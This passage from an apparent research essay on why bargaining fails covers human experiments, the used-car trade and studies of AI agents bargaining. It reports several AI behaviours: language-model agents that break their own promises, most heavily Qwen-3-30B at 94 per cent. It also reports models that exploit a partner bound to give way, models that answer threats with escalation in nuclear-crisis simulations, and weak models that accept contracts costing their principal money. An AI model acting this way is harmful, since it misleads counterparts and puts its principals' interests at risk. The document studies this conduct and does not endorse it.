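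Even with perfect disclosure, the agents would still have to choose a deal. Once A knows that B is strong, both prefer any deal that gives B between 7 and 9 units to a fight. If B is weak, the range is 3 to 5. In the worked case, A's right to make the only offer determined the deal, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's result allows many deals in each range, and they leave open how the agents would settle on one. Suppose A submits a program that pays a strong B 7 units, and B submits one that requires 9. The programs are incompatible, so B reveals nothing and the agents may end up fighting, which would destroy the 2 units they failed to divide.

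## What do experiments with people show?

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell why a deal failed. The two sides may have misjudged each other's limits, expected different splits or carried out threats that neither wanted to carry out. Experimenters can separate these causes because they control what each side knows and how much it can harm the other.

### Trucks and gates

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment on threats. Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and earned a fee for every trip, minus a charge for each second it took. Their shortest routes ran in opposite directions along the same one-lane road. Each player also had a longer private road, but lost money by taking it. Both players could do well by taking turns on the short road, so they had to settle who would wait.

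Some pairs had only the roads. In others, one player could close a gate to block the other's truck, and in the rest both could. According to *The Face of Bargaining*, pairs had the most difficulty agreeing when both players had gates and somewhat less when only one did. Only pairs without gates maximised their earnings. The pairs with gates did much worse than Nash's threat model predicts, since in that model a one-sided threat moves money to its owner without wasting any, and two equal threats cancel out.

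In the trucking game, a player with the only gate did better than the player facing it, but PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) points out that both did better than players in pairs with two gates. A second gate therefore hurt even the player who acquired it, whereas in Nash's model a player facing a threat gains by acquiring one of its own.

Critics questioned whether the experiment was really about threats. A player could close a gate without warning, so gates could be used to harm the other player as well as to threaten them, and pairs with more gates had more ways to cause delay. The money was also imaginary, so players could treat the game as a contest without losing real money. When Philip Gallo ran a version with real money in 1966, pairs earned far more than they did with imaginary money.

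Spoken or written threats can even help. In a pricing game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs who could send threats earned more than pairs who could send only promises or no messages. Both players in that game can see what cooperation would be, and a threat to punish defection supports it. The players in the trucking game, however, disagreed over who should go first, and having a gate did not settle that.

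### Two ideas of an equal split

A series of experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues tested bargaining theory more directly. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) begins with an earlier study by Nydegger and Owen, in which three groups of ten pairs bargained face to face. Each pair in the first group had $1 to divide, and every pair split it evenly. Every pair in the second group did the same, although one player could get no more than 60 cents. This fits the Nash solution, which ignores the deals that the cap removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped player only 37.5 cents.

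The third group divided 60 chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. The Nash solution is scale-invariant, so it gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

A defender of Nash could reply that money is not utility. To address this, Roth and Malouf had players divide 100 lottery tickets in an experiment they first reported in 1979. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If the players made no deal, neither won anything. Nash measured utility by choices among gambles, so for a player who cares only about their own winnings, the number of tickets is the utility. His solution therefore predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them.

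In one game, one player in each pair could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize divided the lottery tickets almost evenly. In eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 35 more tickets than the other on average. A lead of 50 would have made their expected winnings equal. The theory treats knowledge of the other player's prize as irrelevant, but it led players to consider equal expected winnings as well as equal numbers of tickets.

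Money seems to matter here because people are used to comparing it. In a 1981 experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth. They could have argued for equal expected chips, just as others had argued for equal expected money. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that the experimenters expected this, but the players split the tickets evenly. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, suggests that people shared a ranking of what to equalize, with money first, tickets second and chips last, and used the highest one their information allowed.

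### How often the lottery deals failed

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied what each player knew. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so equal expected winnings required a split of 20 tickets to 80. The players could send messages, including claims about their prizes, until a deadline. In half of the conditions, both players knew who had been told what. In the other half, neither could be sure what the other knew. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of negotiations that ended without a deal:

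| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had been told what | Players were unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The terms of the deals depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when that player didn't know them, and moved more than halfway towards equal expected winnings when that player did.

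Uncertainty about what the other player knew raised the failure rate only when the $5 player knew both prizes. The rate was highest when only the $5 player knew both. One likely reason is that a $5 player who asked for 80 tickets had to explain why, and the $20 player could not check the explanation.

Hidden information about payoffs can't easily explain the other failures. Both players knew how many tickets there were and that each wanted more of them. Even when both also knew the prizes, and knew that they both knew them, 17 per cent of negotiations failed.

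The demand game offers an explanation. Suppose the $20 player demands either 20 or 50 tickets and the $5 player demands either 50 or 80. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the $20 player demands 50 with probability 0.375 and the $5 player demands 80 with probability 0.6. Their demands then clash 22.5 per cent of the time, between the failure rates of 17 and 26 per cent observed when both knew the prizes. Roth proposed this kind of explanation in 1985, but Crawford notes that a larger experiment later showed it doesn't fully account for how failure rates vary. This explanation also can't account for the 8 to 14 per cent of deals that failed when neither player knew the other's prize and 50–50 was the only obvious split.

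Another possibility is that players cared about fairness itself. A $5 player who would rather have nothing than an unfair deal has preferences that the ticket count doesn't measure and the other player can't observe. Crawford argues that a simple wish to be fair doesn't fit the players' tactics. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for 50–50. Crawford argues that they wanted to avoid the risk of no deal, and 50–50 was the only split that both players could recognise as equal.

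Even an obvious focal point can fail to coordinate players who prefer different outcomes. In matching games that Crawford and colleagues reported in 2008, making one outcome as little as 2 per cent better for one player than for the other could reduce coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

### Trained expectations

If expectations decide which deal people reach, changing those expectations should change the deal even when the game stays the same. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with 30 students, half of whom could win $40 and half $10. Each player in a pair demanded a number of tickets. If the demands were incompatible, each player either repeated their demand or accepted the other's offer.

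Each student played 25 rounds. In the first 15, two of the three groups unknowingly played a computer. In one of these groups, the computer pushed towards a 20–80 split by never conceding to the $40 players and always conceding to $10 players who left it at least 20 tickets. In the other, it pushed towards 50–50 in a similar way. Students in the third group played one another throughout. In the last ten rounds, all students played members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in rounds 11 to 15.

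| Group | Average tickets for $40 player, when they agreed | Average tickets for $10 player, when they agreed | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards 20–80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 of 50 |
| No training | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 of 50 |
| Trained towards 50–50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 of 50 |

The groups did not converge over the ten rounds. Students who expected a certain split kept meeting others who expected it too, which confirmed their expectation. This is direct evidence that one bargaining game can have several stable outcomes and that the players' history can determine which one they reach. Deals failed less often in the trained groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

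### Commitment and stubbornness

The students in that experiment could always back down. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer studied what happens when some bargainers can't, by adding computer players who never changed their demand. Some people imitated these stubborn players, as Abreu and Gul's theory predicts, while others opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with theirs. But aggressive demands were more common, and standoffs longer, than the theory predicts.

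These results look harsher than those of Chlaß and Miettinen, whose subjects mostly used binding commitments to ask for about half. The difference may come from what the other side could observe. People have a reason to hold out when a commitment might be a bluff, but not when they can see that it is binding.

Giving people a way to leave doesn't necessarily reduce the waste. In a related experiment, bargainers with an outside option imitated stubborn players less and agreed sooner, if they shared a view of what counted as stubborn. But they also walked away too often, so they wasted about as much as bargainers without the option. The experimenters attributed this to a concern for fairness.

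### Failed trades in the field

Laboratory stakes are small, and students may bargain differently from professionals. Field data avoid these problems, but researchers can't see what a deal would have been worth to each side. Larsen, in *The losses from failed negotiations*, notes that nearly all empirical studies of bargaining therefore assume it is efficient.

Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, avoided this assumption by studying about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale market. Dealers first bid for each car at auction. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers through the auction house. Larsen used the bids, the reserve price and the offers each side accepted or refused to estimate what the car was worth to both. In 17 to 24 per cent of negotiations, the pair failed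 to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures eliminated 12 to 23 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

Some loss is unavoidable under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, but Larsen estimated that it would be small in this market. The best possible bargaining procedure, given the two sides' private information, would have captured nearly all the gains from trade, while actual bargaining captured less. By this estimate, most of the loss was avoidable. Private information may still have caused many of the failures, because haggling is not the best possible procedure. The estimate doesn't distinguish between bluffing, mismatched expectations and other causes.

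The mediator who carries the offers also affects whether a deal closes. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that the most effective mediators in the used-car trade were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than the least effective. They did this by helping the sides agree sooner, not by pressing them to keep talking after they disagreed.

Consumers may bargain less successfully than dealers. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, analysed offers on eBay and estimated that for the median product, 37 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

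In a 1995 review, Roth observed that bargaining failed at quite similar rates in field studies, in experiments with hidden information and in experiments without it. He thought this cast some doubt on whether models of hidden information had identified the underlying cause. The failures could still have different causes in each setting, but the comparison suggests that full disclosure would not prevent all of them.

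### What carries over to AI agents

The structure of these games doesn't depend on who plays them. Two programs that make incompatible demands get nothing, just as two students would. Any agent that wants a larger share also has the same incentive to pretend to be stubborn, provided its opponent can't tell that it is pretending.

The failure rates apply much less well to AI agents. Some truckers may have closed their gates out of spite, and some car dealers may have given up because another phone call wasn't worth their time. A program can make a thousand offers with little time or effort, and it need not act out of spite. But speed won't remove the problem of deadlines. Roth and his colleagues found that agreements bunched just before the deadline, and even very fast programs would still face the last moment that Schelling described.

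Shared norms are the most uncertain part. Roth's players agreed as often as they did partly because they brought similar ideas of equality, and the chips experiment suggests that those ideas came from life outside the laboratory. Agents from different developers may bring different ones. Roth and Schoumaker never mixed their trained groups. If they had, and each student had insisted on the split they had learned, a $40 player from the 50–50 group would have demanded 50 tickets, a $10 player from the 20–80 group would have demanded 80, and both would have got nothing. With the groups reversed, the demands would have been 20 and 50, leaving 30 tickets unclaimed.

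## What happens when AI agents bargain with and threaten each other?

Researchers can easily pair programs that have learned to expect different splits. Stastny and colleagues did this in 2021 with simple agents that knew no language. The agents learned in pairs by trial and error, and the researchers then matched each one with a partner from another training run. An agent that has learned to cooperate in general should also do well with a stranger, but one that has learned only its partner's habits may not.

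Two of their four games were social dilemmas with only one way to cooperate. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone.

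The remaining two games were bargaining problems. One was a repeated, lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which one concert gave the higher combined payoff and the other was better for the worse-off player. The second was a new coin game with a joint coin that the players could pick up only by reaching it together. Always collecting the joint coin gave the highest combined payoff, but one player gained more from it. For a more equal result, the player who gained less had to be allowed to take a different coin alone sometimes.

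Some agents used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. LOLA has no rule about fairness. Other agents used a form of tit-for-tat with an explicit rule to maximise either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. These agents learn a joint plan that follows their rule, and punish a partner that departs from it.

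Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for an outcome that was best by at least one of the rules in use, so pairs were not penalized for choosing one among these rules over another. In the social dilemmas, agents from different training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when agents from different runs followed the same rule and steeply when they followed different rules. The exception was LOLA in the new coin game, where nearly all the agents had learned fairly equal outcomes and so had little to disagree about.

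The LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky were given no rule for choosing a concert, yet different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those separate runs failed to meet when paired. Two developers could therefore produce this clash without either of them choosing a rule. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents also punished partners who were only following a different impartial rule, because they mistook some of the partners' moves for defection.

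To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable rules. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. Results improved considerably even when only one of the two agents was flexible.

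But others can exploit a flexible agent. If one agent accepts either rule and its partner accepts only the equality rule, they end up following the equality rule. Each principal therefore has a reason to send an agent with a short list of acceptable rules and hope that the other sends one with a long list, which is Chicken again. Stastny and colleagues also prove that an agent that insists on its own rule, against a partner that insists on another, can get no more than it would have got by adopting the partner's rule. If A and B each hold out for 6 units, A can't end up with more than the 4 that B's rule allowed it.

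These experiments show how the failure works, but not how common it would be. The experimenters chose the conflicting rules, and they discarded training runs in which a tit-for-tat agent learned the wrong concert for its rule. Each agent also knew the other's rewards exactly, so hidden information played no part.

### Language models in Bach or Stravinsky

Language models learn from human writing, which might give them the shared focal points that Stastny's agents lacked. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, each structured as a simple two-player game. Two copies of a model read the story, one from each player's side, and each chooses between two actions without communicating with the other.

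Of the scenarios, 141 have the structure of Bach or Stravinsky. For example, two organisations might prefer different technical standards, but both would rather share either one than use different ones. On average, the copies chose the same option in 47 per cent of these scenarios, slightly below the 50 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at 68 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano did worst, at 23 per cent.

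The models had difficulty choosing between two good outcomes. Hidden information can't explain these failures, because each story describes what every outcome would mean for the model's side, and the two stories mirror each other. The difficulty became worse when Cobben and colleagues replaced the stories with a table of payoffs for actions labelled A and B. The table below shows, for eight of the models, how often two copies of a model coordinated in Bach or Stravinsky and how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in Chicken.

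| Model, paired with its own copy | Bach or Stravinsky, with a story | Bach or Stravinsky, payoffs only | Chicken, with a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 23% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 28% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 36% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 14% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 15% | 36% |
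| Average of all models tested | 47% | 23% | 77% |

A coordination rate far below 50 per cent is unlikely to arise by chance. It means that the copies reliably make the same kind of choice, as identical programs tend to do when they face mirror-image problems. If both insist on their favourite concert, or both give way, they go to different concerts. The stories probably helped because some detail made one option stand out to both copies.

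Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, coordinated 94 per cent of the time without a story, but it doesn't seem to have used the payoffs to do so. In another set of scenarios, one action was better for each player whatever the other did, and without the stories this model chose the worse action in all of them. It probably chose the same label each time regardless of the payoffs, which is enough for copies of a model to settle on the same equilibrium.

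Across all six types of game, pairs of models from different developers did 6 percentage points worse than copies of one model, with the largest drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, mixed pairs did 6 points better on average, because a model that insists on its preferred outcome sometimes met one that gives way. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points in that game from having other partners, while Claude 4.5 Opus, which coordinated well with itself, lost 9.

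The models in these scenarios didn't know who was on the other side. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its counterpart was running the same model. A model that believes this can infer that its copy will probably reason as it does. That should help when both need to take the same cooperative action, and most models did better than the equilibrium benchmark in such games, but it doesn't help two copies decide which of them should give way.

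Sinishaw and colleagues scored each game so that 0 was the result of the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, 1 was the best joint outcome and −1 was the worst joint outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, 0 is the result when both players randomise in equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model, scored −0.88 in this game. With the payoffs used earlier, where a meeting is worth 5 in total, that corresponds to meeting about 6 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and two others. In Bach or Stravinsky, a score in that range corresponds to meeting about three times in four. Several open models did almost as badly as Gemma in a game where the players had to choose different actions.

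The two commercial models in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did much better overall than the 11 open ones, and Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. Among the open models, size didn't predict success. Copies of the same model could solve Bach or Stravinsky with any fixed convention, such as always choosing the outcome preferred by the player named first. Some models may have found such a convention, but it would work with a different model only if that model had found the same one.

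### Chicken, and assurances that backfire

The models looked far more cooperative in Chicken. Across the 379 scenarios, copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 77 per cent of the time, and that outcome was nearly always the one in which both swerve. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the disastrous payoffs from a crash deterred even models that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

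Mutual swerving avoids waste, but it is not an equilibrium. The models avoided a clash by not competing for the better position, just as A and B avoid one if neither commits to demanding 6. This works between two cautious agents, but a partner that expects caution can exploit either of them.

Some of the models tested were ready to take advantage of the other side's commitment to back down. Cobben and colleagues tested six models, adding a sentence or two to each side's instructions to represent an institution that might help. Without any addition, the copies crashed in 6 per cent of the Chicken scenarios. The rate rose to 26 per cent when each side read that the other had promised to swerve, and to 38 per cent when each read that the other had signed a binding contract to do so.

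Each model had read that the other was bound to swerve, so going straight was its best reply. They crashed when both received this assurance and acted on it. This couldn't happen with real contracts, since a driver bound to swerve can't go straight. The 38 per cent is therefore better evidence of how readily models exploit a partner that has bound itself than of what contracts do. The result for promises is more realistic, because two agents can each promise to swerve, believe the other's promise and break their own.

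A mediator worked much better. Each side read that a respected third party had privately advised it to take a particular action, which was its part in a good joint outcome. Across all six types of game, the share of best joint outcomes rose from 62 to 93 per cent. The advice helps the players coordinate, as a coin flip they can both see would. But the experimenters supplied a mediator that both sides had reason to trust, and worked out what it should recommend. Agents with different ideas of fairness would first have to agree on a mediator.

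### Haggling over shares

Most negotiators can talk and revise their offers. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) let two copies of Gemma3-12B do both in what amounts to a demand game over road space. One copy represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both claimed a share of the road and sent a message. They had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

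The agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69 per cent. The rate depended mostly on the character the experimenters assigned to them. When the experimenters told both agents to be aggressive and take as much as possible, about 30 per cent of trials ended in agreement. When they told both to seek a fair division, at least 99 per cent did. When only one agent was told to be fair, the rate was in between.

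Both agents knew how much traffic each side had, and neither had a secret limit. A split in proportion to traffic was the obvious candidate for a focal point. When traffic was equal, that meant half each, the split that nearly all of Schelling's players chose. Yet pairs with equal traffic agreed least often, at 58 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when there were more human drivers and 69 per cent when there were more self-driving cars.

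In all 330 failed trials, at least one agent raised its claim after the other had dismissed its position or pressed it to give way. This happened in under 3 per cent of the successful trials. Successful trials were often shorter, so there were fewer chances for this to happen. Still, raising a claim that is already too high makes a deal harder to reach. In one failed negotiation, the combined claims grew from 105 per cent of the road to 142 per cent over five rounds.

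Two agents can apparently pressure each other and still reach a deal, provided that they also lower their claims. Agents answered pressure with pressure about as often in successful trials as in failed ones. But they lowered their claims after 52 per cent of such messages in successful trials, and after only 24 per cent in failed trials.

If the agents in the experiment hadn't agreed after five rounds, they divided the road in proportion to traffic. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10 per cent, so a breakdown left the agents with about a third less than if they had agreed at once. But a deal in the last round was worth no more overall than a breakdown, and an aggressive agent offered less than its proportional share in that round did better to refuse. The 30 per cent agreement rate therefore mostly reflects one small model playing an assigned role when it had little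 to lose.

Stronger models in a more businesslike setting almost always made a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the sale of goods. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a price for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they reached no agreement. Of 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, 98.9 per cent ended in a deal. People failed to agree far more often in Roth and Murnighan's lottery experiments and in the used-car trade.

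| | Agreed | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | Share left after delay | Contracts that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

Hidden information may have slowed these negotiations, but it rarely prevented a deal. The loss from delay looks large only because Liang and Xu made each extra round reduce the value of a deal by between 10 and 60 per cent for each side, depending on the condition. For software, a round of messages takes seconds, so taking three rounds instead of one would usually do little harm. The last column of the table is more worrying. Nearly a fifth of the time, the weakest models accepted a contract that left one side worse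 off than no deal. This is a failure of skill that a simple automatic check on profit would catch.

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. If each agent insisted on its usual share, a Qwen buyer would demand 70 per cent and an OpenAI seller 60 per cent, and the deal would fail.

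Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies. Swapping the seller and buyer roles moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' models, close to the 30 per cent that Qwen sellers averaged with Qwen buyers. This looks more like a habit of selling cheaply than a principle about fair shares. An agent with this habit will lose money for its principal, but it won't cause many negotiations to break down.

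The division also depended heavily on how patient each agent was told to be. A principal could exploit this by instructing its agent to act as if it were in no hurry. In the experiment, each agent was told both patience levels as facts. In a real negotiation, the agent would have to persuade its counterpart that it was patient, which brings back the problem of bluffing.

A high rate of agreement can also hide a lack of skill. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated buyer or seller with a secret limit. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured and how well they judged the other side's limit. The benchmark tests how agents deal with hidden information, but because the simulated counterpart follows fixed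 rules, it can't test what happens when two agents each wait for the other to give in.

Agents have also traded real goods. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees let Claude agents buy and sell their personal belongings without further human involvement. More capable agents got higher prices when selling and paid lower prices when buying. A failed deal in this kind of trade usually does little harm because another buyer may come along, so these sales are a poor guide to disputes between two parties that can only deal with each other.

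### Promises and self-written contracts

An agent may agree to a deal and then break it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this with a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a small grid of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. Red has mostly red chips and Blue mostly blue ones, so they may need each other's help. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left. Either player can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

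Six models played against copies of themselves. On average they broke 32 per cent of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of the right chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a language model judge turned the agreement into a list of squares on which one player would pay for the other, and a program enforced the list. With these coded contracts, both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games on the same boards. Across all boards, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

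With contracts in ordinary language, only 46 per cent of games ended with both players at the goal, fewer than with no contract. The judge reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. These contracts were about as generous as the coded ones, and both kinds usually covered too few squares for the players to finish. But players with a coded contract went on to make further trades, while those with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

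On 40 of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue could not. These boards pose a bargaining problem because, without a deal, Red can score 70 and Blue gets 0. On a board with suitable routes, Red would score 75 and Blue 65 if Blue paid for two of Red's moves and Red paid for one of Blue's. Yet without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than playing alone.

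A Red player that helps Blue for nothing ends slightly below 70, but Blue gains far more than Red loses, so little or no utility is lost overall. Llama 4 Maverick's combined score across all boards was 97 per cent of the maximum. However, the models failed to take advantage of a strong position. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score on these boards by 68 per cent and had no measurable effect on the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't work out a profitable contract and the route that went with it at the same time, so they settled for balanced agreements.

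Another type of contract let the players trade points instead of moves, which made the arithmetic easier. The terms were then much more lopsided. On the boards that favoured Red, 39 per cent of these contracts required only one player to give points to the other, and among the Qwen models the figure was 74 per cent. Models that seem fair-minded may therefore bargain harder once they can work out how.

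### Threats

Agents in these bargaining experiments had little chance to threaten each other with real harm. Threats were rare in the road negotiations, and in a typical one, an agent said it would claim even more space unless the other side conceded. Carrying out such a threat would have changed nothing, because the claims were already incompatible and the fallback division did not depend on them.

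Threats matter much more in the nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne simulated for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Payne found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

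In the demand game, agents that randomise in equilibrium clash less often when a clash does more harm. Between Payne's models, however, conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. This is closer to the case where two agents each expect the other to back down.

The same models can be cautious elsewhere. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 91 per cent of the Chicken scenarios in GT-HarmBench, many of which also involved high stakes. The difference may be due to the format, since a Chicken scenario describes the disaster in advance and requires only one decision, while a crisis unfolds over many turns. At each turn, a small escalation may look better than a humiliating retreat. A leader who never retreats is in effect committed, and two such leaders are like Schelling's buyer and seller whose final offers cross in the post.

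Role-play is another possible explanation. A model trained on thousands of accounts of nuclear crises may say and do what people expect of a resolute leader, particularly when no one will be harmed. In the road experiment, a few words about an agent's character raised the agreement rate from about 30 per cent to nearly 100. Payne's results are therefore weak evidence about what a model would do with its principal's money or safety at stake. They are better evidence that training does not reliably stop these models from answering a threat with a larger one.

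## Would more capable or more transparent agents avoid the failure?

The language models in those experiments were uneven bargainers, and none could inspect the process that decided its counterpart's moves. Later agents may do better on both counts, and there is a serious case that they would then stop failing to agree. An agent that can predict its counterpart's demand can avoid a clash by asking for exactly what the other leaves. Agents that can read each other's programs don't need to predict, and they can make conditional commitments, such as accepting 5 units if the other's program does the same, rather than choose between a rigid demand and surrender. If capable agents all come to reason about decisions in the same way, each may work out the same fair deal and know that the other has done so.

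### Programs that read each other

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units of utility, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund therefore gets 10,000 more units from cleaning its streets than from fighting global warming, whatever the other fund does. But if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units, while if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000.

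Now suppose each fund submits a computer program to make its choice, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Game theorists call this a program game. Either fund could submit a program that gives to the climate cause if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cleans the streets. If both submit this program, both give to the climate cause. If one fund instead submits a program with different text, its partner cleans the streets, so that fund gets at most 30,000 instead of 40,000.

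McAfee described a program of this kind in 1984, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed the idea into a general theory. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, even without a court to enforce it or a reputation to protect.

Comparing programs' texts is fragile, because renaming one variable is enough to end the cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies more robust programs, which simulate each other instead. A simple one cooperates 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. But every layer has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating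 further, so the chain ends after about 100 layers on average, and both programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperation increased as programs had more information about each other.

Language models can already predict, to some extent, how a program will behave by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no revealing class names, and 84 per cent after the experimenters scrambled every name. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. In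 a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that analysed each other's code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Both games in that experiment were social dilemmas like the funds' problem, so it did not test whether the agents could agree on how to divide something.

### The same tools with 10 units to divide

Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem, which is less encouraging for bargaining. Programs that check for a copy can make any outcome stable as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to hurt it. In the running example this minimum is −4, because B can attack A whatever A does, and A can attack B.

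Each row of the table below describes a program that both agents submit. The program has separate instructions for A and B, so identical copies can play different roles. If the other agent's program doesn't match its own text, the program attacks and demands all 10 units.

| What the matching programs do | A gets | B gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the units evenly | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Give B nearly everything | 1 | 9 | Yes |
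| Make no deal and don't attack | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Make no deal, and each attacks three times in four | −3.75 | −3.75 | Yes |
| Make no deal and always attack | −5 | −5 | No |

An agent that switched to a different program would get at most −4, which is an improvement only in the last row. Even frequent attacks after talks fail can therefore be part of an equilibrium with such programs, whereas attacking at that stage was never part of one without them.

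The funds' problem also has many program equilibria, but the way to cooperate there is obvious, whereas A and B may prefer different deals. If A submits the program for (6, 4) and B submits the one for (4, 6), the texts don't match, so both attack and each gets −5. More robust programs wouldn't attack over a harmless difference in wording, but their designers would still have to decide which divisions to accept.

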